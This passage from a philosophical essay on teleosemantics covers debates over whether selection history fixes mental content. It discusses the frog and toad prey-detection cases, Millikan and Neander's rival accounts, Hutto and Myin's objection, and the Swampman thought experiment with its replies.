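Dennett illustrated the difficulty with the brain circuits that many animals, from fish to humans, have for detecting patterns symmetrical about a vertical axis. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that these circuits are so common because, before there were churches and bridges, almost nothing in an animal's surroundings looked symmetrical in this way except another animal facing it. The circuit could therefore be interpreted as signalling *vertical symmetry*, *someone is looking at you*, or *predator, mate or rival*. Dennett thought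 that we can support an interpretation by showing how well it makes sense of the design, and that there is no deeper fact for it to match.

### What the past settles and what it leaves open

Millikan replied in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, her chapter in Ross, Brook and Thompson's (2000) edited volume on Dennett, that "Indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history." We may never find out whether the symmetry circuit spread because it helped fish escape predators, but either it did or it didn't, and nobody's interpretation can change that.

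Usher's point applies to a puzzle she reports from Fodor. People seem to repress some painful truths. The function of our belief-forming machinery may be to produce true beliefs, in which case repression is a malfunction, or it may be to produce true beliefs except for those it is supposed to repress. Usher sees no practical way to tell which. There may be none, but if our ancestors did better because they repressed certain truths, then repression has a function whether or not anyone can show it.

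Millikan also argues that Dennett gets the order of explanation backwards. If you could see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks on it looked like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, you would expect the rest of the sheet to match the city only if you thought someone had drawn a map. In the same way, a few sensible actions give you reason to expect more only if you assume that selection, or something selection produced, shaped the creature to act sensibly. The intentional stance therefore relies on facts about design. This seems right about why the stance works, and Dennett could accept it, but it doesn't show that a creature's history gives each of its states one definite content.

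Her argument about holism comes closer to showing this. W. V. Quine, an American philosopher, argued in 1960 that translators could write conflicting manuals for the same language that each fitted everything its speakers say and do. His reasoning, like Davidson's, relied on the way beliefs and meanings depend on each other. An interpreter who changes the meaning of one word can compensate by changing others, so the whole assignment of meanings can shift at once. Millikan points out that natural selection has no beliefs and draws no inferences, so its "purposes" do not form a network that someone could reassign in this way. Uncertainty about what a peacock's tail is for doesn't make the function of its eyes uncertain.

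Millikan accepts that selection histories are sometimes unclear in a more local way. The peacock's tail may be an awkward compromise between flying and attracting mates. A sense organ could likewise have been selected for carrying two slightly different kinds of information, which would make its signals equivocal. Unusual conditions can also make the signals of a well-designed system equivocal. A stereoscope shows each eye a different picture, but you see only one, and there is no answer to which of the two you are seeing. She even allows that some states that influence behaviour have no content, but she insists that it is a definite matter which states have definite content, which have indefinite content and which have none.

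Millikan has the better argument on whether functions exist before anyone interprets them, and Dennett's own example supports her. He imagines two identical machines in Panama, one chosen for the job and one delivered by mistake. They accept the same coins, so an interpreter who only watched them would interpret them the same way. Yet Dennett holds that their first Qs differ in meaning because of how each machine came to be there. The claim that our intentionality is derived is also weaker than it sounds, because Dennett says that natural selection represents nothing, so it has no intentionality to pass on.

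But Dennett is right that even a complete history can support more than one description. When a fish escaped because its symmetry circuit responded to a pike, the symmetry of the pike's face and the danger it posed both help explain why the circuit was useful, and a more detailed record would still include both.

### Frogs, flies and specks

Philosophers have mostly argued about this using the example of a frog. A 1959 study by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found that some of the nerve fibres running from a frog's eye to its brain respond to small, dark, moving things. A frog snaps at flies, but it will also snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. If the state that guides its tongue represents *fly*, then it misrepresents the pellet, but if it represents *small, dark, moving thing*, then it is accurate.

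Fodor argued in 1990 that selection cannot decide between these contents. Suppose that in the frog's natural habitat the small, dark, moving things are all flies, and the flies are all small, dark and moving, so that the two properties are coextensive:

1. Snapping at flies kept ancestral frogs alive.
2. Every snap at a fly was also a snap at a small, dark, moving thing.
3. So snapping at small, dark, moving things kept them alive equally well.
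4. So we can describe the function of the frog's detector either way.

If the content of the state depends on which description we choose, it is not independent of us.

The usual reply is that selection *for* a property requires the property to cause success, as the heart's pumping did and its thumping did not. Suppose that *buzzing thing* is also coextensive with *fly* in the frogs' habitat, and that frogs ignore the noise. Buzzing neither triggered the snap nor fed the frog, so there was no selection for snapping at buzzing things.

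Fodor answered in 1996 that some properties could never occur separately. Every figure with three angles has three straight sides, and he assumed that by a law of nature every creature with a heart has kidneys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a reply based on the effects of such properties. Having a heart and having kidneys have different effects, so an animal could have a detector sensitive to heartbeats but not to anything kidneys do, and selection could favour the detector for that sensitivity. Having three angles and having three sides may have the same effects. In that case they are arguably one property, and the thoughts TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL are two ways of representing it. The thoughts could differ in their parts, since one contains the concept of an angle and the other the concept of a side.

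In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini extended the objection to evolutionary theory as a whole. They argued that nothing in nature makes it true that selection was for one of two linked traits. A breeder can select sheep for their wool, and not for some trait that always accompanies good wool, because good wool is her goal, but nature has no goals. A law about which traits succeed might also distinguish the two traits, by determining what would have happened if one had occurred without the other. But Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini held that there are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on everything else about the animal and its surroundings.

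Elliott Sober, whose distinction they were attacking, replied that "selection for" describes causes, and that causes do not need minds. He had earlier illustrated the distinction with a child's toy that has several shelves, each with smaller holes than the one above. The smallest balls in the toy happen to be green. If you shake it, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. You could check this by painting a large ball green. The toy has no intentions, and we can know why these balls reached the bottom without a general law about which balls do so. This seems to answer the attack, but it helps only when one of the linked properties had no causal role, and in the frog's case being small, dark and moving did have one.

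### When every step was useful

Neander described the harder problem in 1995, with the example of a gene in an antelope. The gene changed the shape of the animal's haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood. As a result:

1. the antelope took up more oxygen;
2. it could therefore move to higher ground;
3. there it found richer pasture in summer;
4. it was better fed, and so healthier and harder to catch;
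5. it was more likely to survive and breed.

Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of these effects, since each led to the next. None of them is a mere side effect, as thumping is. If a trait's function is what selection favoured it for, the new haemoglobin's function is to produce the whole chain of effects.

The frog's detector also has a chain of useful effects. It responded to small, dark, moving things, which led the frog to catch them and get nutrients that helped it survive and breed. The visible features and the nutrients both helped cause the detector's success. This would still be so if many of the small, dark, moving things in the habitat were not food, so the problem doesn't depend on the two properties being coextensive. Dretske's magnetic bacteria are another case, because they reached safety by following the magnetic field. Price argued that every trait has a single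 correct function and proposed rules for finding it, but the philosopher Berent Enç doubted that her rules work.

Being a *fly* may not be one of the useful properties because, as Usher points out, following Nicholas Agar, anything equally nutritious would have fed the frog just as well. Usher adds that if a frog could tell flies from mosquitoes but always ate both, a theory like Millikan's could not give the frog's two states different contents. This may be acceptable for frogs but less so for a person who can tell two brands of tea apart, though a person is likely to have other uses for the difference.

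Philosophers who agree that history determines content have drawn different conclusions about the frog:

| | Content of the frog's state | Reason | Does it misrepresent a lead pellet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | The prey-catching system fed earlier frogs only when there was food where they snapped | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | The visual system has the function of responding to things of this kind | No |
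| Agar | Small, dark, moving food | All the properties that helped to cause the selection belong in the content | Yes |
| Papineau | Probably nothing definite | Content becomes definite through the way beliefs serve desires, and a frog may have neither | No settled answer |

In a 1998 reply to Fodor, Papineau argued that earlier defenders of teleosemantics had overlooked the importance of beliefs and desires. The object of a desire determines which of a belief's many useful effects matter to its content. A frog that simply snaps has no separate desire to determine this.

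Millikan concedes that her own answer is vague. When a flick of the tongue helps a frog, we could say it worked because a fly was there, or something nutritious, or certain protein molecules, and she doubts that any principle makes one of these the correct explanation. But she denies that the frog's state could mean *little black speck*, because being a black speck played no part in what happened between the flick and the next generation of frogs.

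Millikan is right about what happened after the flick. But something dark and moving was needed to produce the flick, and this too is part of the history. She can leave it out because, on her theory, the consumer of a representation fixes its content. So the history alone doesn't settle whether the content is food or specks. To get food, Millikan also needs the claim that content depends on the consumer's success, which Neander rejects.

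### What a sense has the function of responding to

Neander developed her theory over many years and defended it most fully in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). According to Egan's *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, the book mainly aims to defend a version of teleosemantics for the mental states that cognitive science deals with, and is limited to low-level cognition that doesn't involve concepts. It covers how a toad sees a worm, for example, but not how a person thinks about tomorrow.

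The central idea is the response function. In Neander's sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. When you look at a tomato, its redness causes your visual system to go into a certain state, RED. If selection favoured visual systems partly because they did this, then going into RED in response to red things is one of their functions, and RED represents red.

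Neander's theory gives the frog's state a different content from Millikan's. A frog's visual system reacts the same way to a fly and to a pellet of the right size. It has never been sensitive to nutrients, so selection can't have favoured it for that. It was sensitive to a thing's size, darkness and motion, so the state represents those features. The sensitivity was worth having because such things were usually nutritious, but on Neander's theory their being nutritious isn't part of the content. The same reasoning excludes the absence of disease in the fly, and leads her to hold that the kimu see red and not safety.

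Her theory now faces the problem of distal content. A fly affects the frog only through the light that reaches its eye, so the visual system also responds to that light. Neander adds a second condition to deal with this. A state R of a sensory system represents C, and not some nearer item P that carries information about C, if

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
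2. if selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to P, it did so because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The visual system responded to a small, dark, moving thing by responding to the pattern of light the thing sent to the eye, and not the other way around. So the system's state represents the thing rather than the light.

The second condition may place the content too far back in the causal chain. Suppose that chemical changes turn a berry red as it ripens, and that birds evolved a visual state that red berries produce. Ripening causes the redness, which causes the state, so the bird's visual system responds to ripeness as well as to colour. It responds to colour as a means of responding to ripeness, so the condition implies that the bird sees the berry as *ripe* and not as red. Neander could accept this, but she wanted perception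 to represent visible features, and ripeness is not visible in the sense she had in mind.

Peter Schulte has suggested another requirement, that a constancy mechanism must produce the state. Such a mechanism keeps a perception steady while the signals at the senses change. For example, a plate seems to stay the same size when someone carries it away from you, though its image on your retina shrinks. This helps explain why you see the plate and not the image. Schulte adds further conditions because constancy alone does not determine how far beyond the eye the content should reach.

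### What toads turn towards

Neander based her answer partly on experiments by Jörg-Peter Ewert, a German neuroethologist (someone who studies the nervous mechanisms behind natural behaviour). In *Neuroethology of releasing mechanisms* (1987), he describes how a toad catches prey by turning towards it, approaching, fixing both eyes on it and snapping. The toad tells prey from other things by certain spatial and temporal features of the stimulus.

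To find these features, Ewert put a toad in a glass cylinder and moved a small, dark cardboard shape around it at a steady speed. He counted how many times a minute the toad turned to follow the shape. The toad could not smell or taste anything useful, so the turning had to depend on what it saw. He then varied the size and shape of the cardboard:

| Shape | Effect of making it larger |
|---|---|
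| A strip moving in the direction of its length, as a worm does | The toad turned towards it more often, up to a limit |
| A strip moving at right angles to its length | The toad turned less often, and soon hardly at all |
| A square | The toad turned more often at first, then less often, and it avoided large squares |

The comparison between the strips is the most informative, because the toad treats one as prey and ignores the other even when they have the same area, darkness and speed. The toad must therefore be sensitive to how a thing's shape relates to its direction of travel, so "small, dark and moving" only roughly describes what it treats as prey.

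Ewert also recorded from cells in the optic tectum, a brain area that receives signals from the eyes. One class of these cells fires most for the strip moving lengthways, less for the square, and least for the strip moving broadside, which roughly matches the toad's behaviour. Ewert's *Neural correlates of key stimulus and releasing mechanism* (1997) describes tectal cells whose fibres run down to the medulla and spinal cord, where they can influence movement.

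On Neander's theory, these cells represent something like *small, elongated and moving lengthways*. To explain how a toad picks out prey, we have to say which visible features its brain detects, and in what order. If we begin by saying that the cells signal *food*, we leave this out. Neander argues that in standard theories of vision, too, the visible surface of an object is represented before any hidden property.

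Even a state with such a modest content can misrepresent, which critics once thought impossible. Damage to the visual system can produce the state at the wrong time. A frog with an injured thalamus, another part of the brain involved in the sorting, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. On Neander's theory that is a mistake, since a hand is not small and worm-like.

The experiments show what toads' brains respond to now. To draw conclusions about functions, we also have to assume that ancestral toads responded to the same features and benefited from it. That is reasonable, though Ewert notes that experience can partly change what a toad recognizes as prey, so some of the relevant history may lie within the toad's own lifetime. A bigger limitation is that the results also fit Millikan's theory. She can agree that the cells respond to worm-like shapes and hold that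 they signal to the rest of the toad that there is food.

Neither theory is obviously wrong about the toad. One describes what the visual system is supposed to react to, the other what has to be there for the snap to succeed, and selection favoured the toad's equipment for both. If a toad snaps at cardboard, its visual system has worked as it should, but its snap has failed. We can say this without deciding which of the two facts to call "the content" of the cells' firing.

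Neander's answer creates a problem for the larger theory. When you mistook crumpled paper for a cat, the paper really was a small, pale thing moving close to the ground. By her reasoning, your early visual states may have represented it correctly, and the mistake arose only when you applied the concept CAT. But her theory doesn't cover concepts, so it doesn't explain the kind of mistake that a theory of content most needs to explain.

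### Whether a function can make anything true or false

In books published in 2013 and 2017, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make a more general objection. They accept that selection gives organisms states with the job of tracking things in the world, and that such states can fail at their job, but they deny that this amounts to content. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, illustrate tracking with car headlights that come on automatically when the light drops. A faulty sensor may switch them on at noon. Hutto and Myin would say that states of this kind guide a response without representing things as being one way or another, so they can't be true or false. They conclude that basic minds have no content, and that content arises only with social practices such as language.

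According to Mann and Pain, Hutto and Myin's objection requires a state with content to be capable of being true or false and to represent its object in a particular way. The first requirement matters for any theory of content. Hutto and Myin argue that teleosemantics can't meet it, because adding a biological function to a correlation doesn't turn the correlation into a truth condition.

The reply is that Millikan's theory starts from the correspondence that a bee's dance, for example, is *supposed* to have with one particular place, rather than from correlation. The dance can lack that correspondence, and then it is false. Mann and Pain allow that the objection may succeed against Dretske and Neander, whom they interpret as adding functions to correlations. They may concede too much about Neander, because a response function concerns what is supposed to cause a state, and the state can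 occur without that cause.

Hutto and Myin could say that a dance that doesn't correspond to nectar has only malfunctioned and isn't false. But the dance specifies a direction and a distance, and whether it succeeds depends on what is at that place. If this isn't enough to make the dance false, they need to say what is missing. They might say it lacks a role in reasoning, since bees do not (as far as anyone knows) notice when two dances contradict each other. That would be a reason to deny that dances are beliefs, but it is less clear why it would be a reason to deny that they have truth conditions.

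The second requirement comes from cases like Venus, which people once knew as both the morning star and the evening star. Someone could believe that the morning star is a planet and doubt that the evening star is, so the two thoughts seem to represent Venus in different ways. Selection doesn't distinguish between them, because whatever happened to the one star happened to the other. Mann and Pain deny that a theory of content has to meet this requirement, and cite Millikan's 2017 attempt to explain such cases without different ways of representing an object. It is hard to see why a bee's dance should meet it. For human beliefs, a teleosemanticist still needs to explain how the two thoughts differ, but the difference might lie in the mental symbols and how people use them, as with TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL.

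### How much can stay open

The content of a mental state could be independent of interpretation even if it were quite indeterminate. Selection history might rule out most of the candidate contents and leave several, but which ones it left would not depend on anyone's interpretation.

Some indeterminacy hardly matters. If the frog's state could mean either *nutritious thing* or *thing containing certain proteins*, nearly every snap will be correct on both readings or mistaken on both. The choice between *food* and *small, dark, moving thing* matters more, because snapping at the pellet is a mistake only if the content is *food*, and the ability to explain error was supposed to be the main advantage of teleosemantics. Millikan and Neander each give a definite answer by adding a claim about which functions fix content. Neander supports her claim partly by asking which contents are useful in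 the science of perception. This need not bring back the interpreter, since what a visual system responds to doesn't depend on scientists' decision to study it.

Even these additions may not help with a case in Dennett's chapter. Some people have a word, "glug", for an explosive gas in their marshes. All the glug they have met was methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, and they call it glug. Methane and acetylene are both gaseous hydrocarbons, and we can't tell from these people's past use of the word whether it means *methane* or *gaseous hydrocarbon*. Dennett says there is no fact about whether they have made a mistake. A teleosemanticist can agree with him about acetylene and still hold that they would be wrong to call a bank of fog "glug", because fog was never part of why the word was useful.

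The theory would fail if cases like acetylene were typical. If history always left open a content that fitted whatever set off a mental state, only an interpreter could say that you were mistaken about the crumpled paper. CAT seems less vulnerable because people use it for many purposes. They stroke cats, feed them, keep them away from birds and take them to the vet, and the content *small pale thing moving close to the ground* would not explain why those activities succeed. The frog's state has only one use, guiding the tongue, so its history rules out far fewer contents.

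## Swampman and beings without a history, 1976 to the present

The many uses people make of CAT can fix its content only if those uses have actually happened. A physical duplicate of you who came into existence by accident a moment ago could crouch, hold out a hand and say "Here, puss". A state just like your CAT would help to cause this, but she would never have stroked or fed a cat, and she would have no ancestors who did. According to teleosemantics, her state wouldn't be about cats, or about anything else. Many philosophers find this so hard to believe that they reject the theory.

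### From accidental rabbits to Swampman

The earliest case of this sort was about functions rather than thoughts. In a 1976 criticism of Wright's analysis, Christopher Boorse imagined rabbits that came into being by accident. Their hearts would pump blood as well as any other rabbit's, and it seems natural to say that those hearts are for pumping, even though no earlier heart's pumping explains why they are there.

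Donald Davidson told the best-known version in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

Davidson used Swampman to illustrate a historical view of his own, and critics of teleosemantics later made Swampman their standard counterexample. Davidson said that Swampman can't recognize Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and that Swampman means nothing by the sounds he makes and has no thoughts. In 1984 Millikan had already said much the same about an accidental double of her reader, but for a different reason. She explains in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that Davidson was concerned with Swampman's lack of a personal past,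 in which he could have learned words by dealing with things, while she was more concerned with his lack of an evolutionary past.

Davidson denied that Swampman has thoughts, even though anyone could easily interpret the creature. In his view, what a word means depends partly on the circumstances in which the speaker learned it, and Swampman hasn't learned any words.

The objection to teleosemantics goes like this:

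1. Swampman is physically identical to Davidson as he was just before the lightning struck.
2. So he behaves as Davidson would have done, and the same processes in his brain cause the behaviour.
3. A creature like that has at least some thoughts that are about things.
4. No selection or learning has shaped anything in him.
5. So a mental state can have content without a history of selection or learning.

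Almost everyone grants that Swampman lacks some of what Davidson had. He has no wife, and he doesn't remember Davidson's wedding, since people can only remember what happened to them. He may not even be able to think about Davidson's wife in particular, because he has never met her. Many philosophers who reject teleosemantics would accept this, because they too hold that people with identical brains can think about different things. The dispute is over whether Swampman has any thoughts at all. Standing in the swamp, he seems to notice that the water is wet and that he would be better off on the bank.

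Papineau has acknowledged that the objection rests on more than intuition. Theories in the tradition of Ramsey and Russell, which don't appeal to selection, could also explain why Swampman gets dry if there is a bank where he thinks there is one. If they explain his success as well as teleosemantics explains success in ordinary cases, selection history seems to add nothing.

### A car that nobody made

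In the 1990s Dretske replied that we should not trust our intuitions about such cases. Suppose a car exactly like yours forms by accident in a scrapyard. It has a needle on the dashboard that never moves, however much fuel is in the tank. Nobody made the needle to show the fuel level, so it isn't failing to do anything. We are inclined to call it a broken fuel gauge only because it resembles gauges that people did make for this purpose. Dretske thought we make the same mistake when we credit Swampman with thoughts.

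The example shows that resemblance can mislead us about functions, but it is less clear that resemblance misleads us about Swampman. Most people will probably stop thinking the gauge is broken once they remember how the car came to exist. But they can keep Swampman's origin firmly in mind and still believe that he knows he is wet.

### Whether present abilities could fix content

Perhaps Swampman's thoughts get their content from how he would react to things. For example, water would prompt his "water" thoughts, and Davidson's wife would prompt his "wife" thoughts. Millikan argues that such abilities can't fix what a thought is about unless we also appeal to history.

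Swampman's actual later encounters are not enough to determine what his thoughts are about. He may never come across molybdenum or learn more about it, although he has the same brain states as a man who could think about it. He will also make mistakes. If he sees the wife's sister, Elise, in the garden and takes her for the wife, his "wife" thought occurs in response to Elise.

So we would have to consider encounters that Swampman *could* have and decide which of them count. Davidson's wife could wear a disguise that would always keep him from recognizing her. A woman in Australia may look just like her, and he would greet that woman as his wife if she moved to Berkeley. Without his glasses, he may recognize hardly anything. If we allow him glasses, it isn't obvious whether to allow him a telescope, or an electron microscope and its manual. He would also mistake mechanical rabbits at Disneyland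 for real ones.

We could try to exclude the misleading cases by requiring normal conditions but, as with the mouse that runs from cats, it is hard to say which conditions are normal without going back to history. A visitor to Disneyland is in conditions that are quite usual for human beings. Conditions that are good for recognizing one thing may be bad for recognizing another. Millikan can tell a viola from a violin by sight at close range but not from thirty feet away. We can at least ask in what conditions Davidson learned to tell things apart, but we can't ask this about Swampman because he has never learned to do so.

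Millikan admits that she is challenging her opponents to supply a principle and has not proved that none exists. Her argument is strongest for thoughts about particular people or rare metals. It is weaker for the thought that the water is wet, because almost any encounter that would produce this thought seems to involve wetness. Her opponents could also accept that Swampman's thoughts have less definite content than Davidson's without conceding that they have no content.

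### What a science of people covers

Millikan argues that the dispute over Swampman is about more than how to use the word "thought". For contrast, she recalls William James's story about campers who circled a tree while a squirrel on the trunk kept its belly towards them. They argued over whether they had gone round the squirrel. They had, if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and then behind it. To show that the Swampman dispute is not verbal in this way, she asks which things a single science can study together.

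Her answer is based on what she calls real kinds, groups of things about which we can make many generalizations that are reliable for a reason. You can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and selection removes most harmful changes. Human beings form a real kind in the same way. Davidson and Swampman also form one, for a moment, because they are physically identical. But Davidson can belong to both kinds without making Swampman human, just as sharing a club with a man doesn't make you a member of his other clubs.

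Millikan accepts that we can infer some of Swampman's traits from those of people, but only because he is stipulated to be a copy of Davidson. Human beings generally salivate at food, so Davidson probably does, and so Swampman probably does too. Without the stipulation, the inference fails, because nothing in nature connects the traits of human beings with those of things that form by accident in swamps. Accidents could produce a series of objects, each only slightly different from the last, leading from Swampman to an elephant or the Eiffel Tower.

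She concludes that psychology does not cover Swampman and that none of his organs has a function. She argues that he doesn't use his brain correctly or incorrectly, so he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and therefore does not think. The last step relies on her theory, since a critic who believes that Swampman thinks will deny that thinking requires an organ with a function. Her account of real kinds allows us to draw the boundary around thinkers by descent but doesn't require it.

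She also wonders, half seriously, whether Swampman is possible. Biologists say that large molecules such as haemoglobin won't form if you just throw their parts together. Physics seems to allow Davidson's decay to run in reverse, but then Swampman would be running backwards too, with "memories" of the movements he was about to make.

### Water and a silicon implant

The most common defence of teleosemantics compares thoughts with water. We recognize water by its look, taste and location, but chemists discovered that it is H2O. Hilary Putnam imagined a liquid that seems just like water but has a different composition, XYZ, and nobody thinks this refutes the chemists' discovery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theories are usually meant as accounts of the real nature of mental states, and being able to recognize such states doesn't make us experts on their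 nature. In 1996 Neander compared Swampman with an accidental duplicate of a cow, which biologists would not count as a cow because it doesn't descend from cows.

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson objected in 1997 that teleosemantics doesn't fit with what we care about in a belief. Papineau gives a slightly simplified version of their example in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001). A patient can no longer form certain beliefs, and surgeons replace part of her brain with a silicon implant that restores the ability perfectly. The implant might be said to get a history from its engineers' beliefs and desires, so suppose the surgeons mistakenly used an exact copy that had formed by accident in the laboratory overnight. If the patient found out, it would be absurd for her to complain that her new beliefs had no selection history.

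Papineau replies by distinguishing a belief's role, which is what we ordinarily expect of a belief, such as arising from perception and guiding action, from what fills that role. In his view, teleosemantics is the claim that states with a selection history fill this role in the actual world. We care about the role, so we would care just as much about whatever filled it in an imagined world. Similarly, someone dying of thirst in a distant desert would drink from a pool of XYZ, an imagined substance that plays the role of water, but this doesn't show that water isn't H2O. If many Swamppeople actually existed, that would be evidence against teleosemantics, because states without a selection history would often fill the role.

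This answers the objection by making the theory claim less. Swampman has no beliefs if "belief" names whatever fills the role in our world, but he has them if it names the role itself. In 2001 Papineau was content to leave this open, and Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson replied that his theory now hardly differed from functionalism, the view that a belief is any state that plays a certain causal role. Kim, another critic, argued in 2021 that if a history is part of what it is to be a belief, nothing could be a belief without one, even in an imagined world. That seems right, so anyone who holds that history *makes* our thoughts mean what they do can't treat Swampman as irrelevant. In 2022 Papineau concluded that Swampman would have no representations.

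### The first creature with a new state

Even if only real cases count against the theory, Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that there have been plenty. Before any creature had representations, one must have acquired a new internal state by mutation. The state occurred when a certain thing was nearby and made the creature respond in a way that helped it survive. Its offspring inherited the state and behaved in the same way. On the teleosemantic view, the offspring's state could represent something because it had a selection history, though only one generation long. The first creature's state represented nothing because it lacked such a history, even though it did everything that the offspring's state did.

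Peters adds that every kind of representation must have had a first owner like this, so teleosemanticists can't dismiss the case as a rare exception. If they say that representation evolved gradually, he replies that it must still have appeared at some point.

That reply seems too quick. Sand can gradually become a heap without any single grain making the difference, and selection may likewise give a state a function over many generations. The case also has much less intuitive force than Swampman, because few people will be shocked that the first occurrence of a very simple state in a very simple animal had no content. The same is arguably true of functions, since we can say that the first organ to push fluid round a body did so by luck and that pumping became its function later.

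Graham Macdonald raised a related worry in 1989, that if the mother's state represented nothing, selection can't have favoured it for representing something. This is like the complaint that content comes too late in Dretske's account of learning, and teleosemanticists can give the same answer, that selection favoured the state because of what it coincided with, and this history gives later states their content.

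### Schulte's objection and Papineau's second answer

In 2020 Peter Schulte questioned the comparison with water on different grounds. Water is H2O and also the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the earth, but only the first fact tells us what water is. Schulte says this is because being H2O explains the features by which we recognize water. We recognize thoughts by what causes them and what they lead people to do, and these features depend on the current state of the brain. Swampman has all of them without a selection history, so such a history doesn't seem to explain them.

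Schulte suggested that teleosemanticists could respond that our everyday idea of a thought includes a standard that false thoughts fail to meet. A selection history could then explain where the standard comes from. Papineau rejected this response. If the standard is only that some thoughts count as correct and others as incorrect, a theory that doesn't appeal to history can also supply it, by giving thoughts truth conditions. If the standard is that thoughts are *designed* to be true, critics will deny that the everyday idea includes it.

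Papineau instead argued in 2022 that Schulte was asking for the wrong sort of explanation. The members of a natural kind share many features, and something must explain why these features go together. Every copy of *Moby Dick* begins with the same words because all of them derive from the same original. Tigers resemble each other for a similar reason. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have keen senses and can swoop because selection shaped each of them for catching insects in the air, not because they share an ancestor that caught flies.

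Papineau thinks that systems of representation are like the insect-catchers. He lists several features that usually occur together:

- One part of the system keeps an internal state in step with some distant condition, and another part uses the state to act suitably.
- There are different states for different conditions, such as insects in different directions.
- The system can recognize the same thing in varied circumstances, as a monkey can recognize a leopard from different angles and in different light.
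- It passes through intermediate stages, representing edges before it represents solid shapes.
- Learning adjusts both what sets off a state and what the creature does in response.

Eyes have evolved separately dozens of times, so common descent can't explain why these features recur together. Papineau thinks the features recur together because selection repeatedly favoured creatures that fitted their behaviour to their circumstances. He infers that having been selected for this is what makes something a system of representation.

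This does identify something that history explains and the make-up of a single brain does not. But an explanation of why features usually go together need not apply to every case in which they do. Papineau holds that nothing can be an aerial insectivore without the right selection history. Yet if a swallow formed by accident and spent the summer catching flies in the air, it would be strange to deny that it was an aerial insectivore. It would just have acquired its abilities in an unusual way, and we could say the same of Swampman.

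### Two laboratories

More recently, the philosopher Richmond has argued that Swampman can tell us something about psychology even if he is not an example of anything psychologists study. Ewert's pieces of cardboard were not prey, but they showed what a toad relies on when it hunts. Neuroscientists reason similarly when they find that an animal can perform a task as well as before without a certain part of its brain. Swampman is a person with only the history removed, so we can ask whether psychological explanations still work without it.

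Suppose that Davidson goes to one laboratory and Swampman to another, and neither laboratory knows which of them it has. Both test their visitor's memory, track his eye movements, scan his brain and model how he represents things. Richmond sees no reason why the second laboratory should do any worse. He concludes that explanations that appeal to representation don't depend on selection history. Teleosemanticists themselves say that we should define representation by its role in such explanations, so he thinks they should leave history out of the definition.

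The argument is harder to resist than the original objection because it doesn't assume that Swampman has any thoughts. A teleosemanticist could reply that the second laboratory does well only because its scientists take their visitor for an ordinary human being, and so assume that his eyes are for seeing and that misjudging the length of a line is an error. Richmond points out that scientists often study animals whose evolutionary history they don't know, but those scientists still assume that the animals have one.

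Even so, the second laboratory's models would predict Swampman's behaviour just as well after the scientists learned the truth. The scientists might lose a reason to call some of his responses mistakes, but this matters only if nothing about him in the present could provide one. Papineau gives a more modest reason to care about history. If someone has turned a bicycle into a spinning wheel, knowing where it came from helps us understand its quirks. But he accepts that if we already knew all its causal powers, its history would teach us nothing more about what it can do now. His example shows that history is useful to investigators, but not that it is part of what representation is.

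### Whether Swampman feels anything

One might say that Swampman feels cold and wet, though he can't think that he is. Papineau tried a similar answer when a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau thought that if they are conscious, that is a reason not to. Sundt-Ohlsen replied that cows and pigs are presumably conscious too, and most people think it acceptable to kill them painlessly. Killing a person seems worse because people make plans and form relationships, which creatures without contentful thoughts could not do. Papineau then returned to his answer about the implant, that our moral concern depends on the role a belief plays and not on what fills that role.

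It is also hard to see how Swampman could have experiences like ours without any content. If he looks at a tree and has the experience that Davidson would have had, it seems to him that there is something tall and green in front of him. If he had the same experience while looking at a painted screen, things would not be as they seemed. His experience can therefore be accurate or inaccurate, so it has content. Perhaps someone can feel dizzy without anything seeming to be the case, but this is much less plausible for seeing a tree.

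The alternative is to deny that Swampman feels anything. Dretske accepted this because he held that what an experience is like depends on what it represents. Peters calls Dretske's view strong representationalism, on which conscious experience is representational content that meets certain further conditions. Michael Tye, another defender of this view, at first held that Swampman would be conscious but later agreed with Dretske.

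Peters argues that on this combination of views consciousness makes no difference to what creatures do. If the new state in his example is the first conscious one, the mother isn't conscious, because her state has no history, but her offspring are, and they all behave alike. Yet the pain of touching a hot plate surely makes you pull your hand away. Dretske could say that the content of the offspring's state is a structuring cause, which helps explain why the state leads to this movement. That would give consciousness a role in the explanation, but only a past one, whereas the pain you feel *now* seems to move your hand.

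In 1998, while he still thought Swampman was conscious, Tye proposed that a creature without a design could represent things by tracking them in whatever conditions it was doing well. Peters replies by describing a creature that always flees from a harmless, slithery animal. Fleeing wastes energy, so on Tye's proposal the state that causes it represents nothing and is not conscious. Then the slithery animals catch a disease that would kill the creature. Fleeing now helps it, so the state becomes conscious, although nothing in the creature or its behaviour has changed. Teleosemanticists can avoid such problems by keeping their theory of content separate from any theory of consciousness, but they must then explain how a tree can look green to someone whose experience has no content.

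### How soon Swampman could begin to think

The result would be easier to accept if it applied only to Swampman's first moments. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, holds that a system can acquire functions by learning from feedback or by doing things that help it survive, even if it never evolved. His example is a child who learns to clap because it makes a parent smile. Making the parent smile becomes a function of the clapping, and the same would be true of a swamp child with no evolutionary history who learned to clap in this way.

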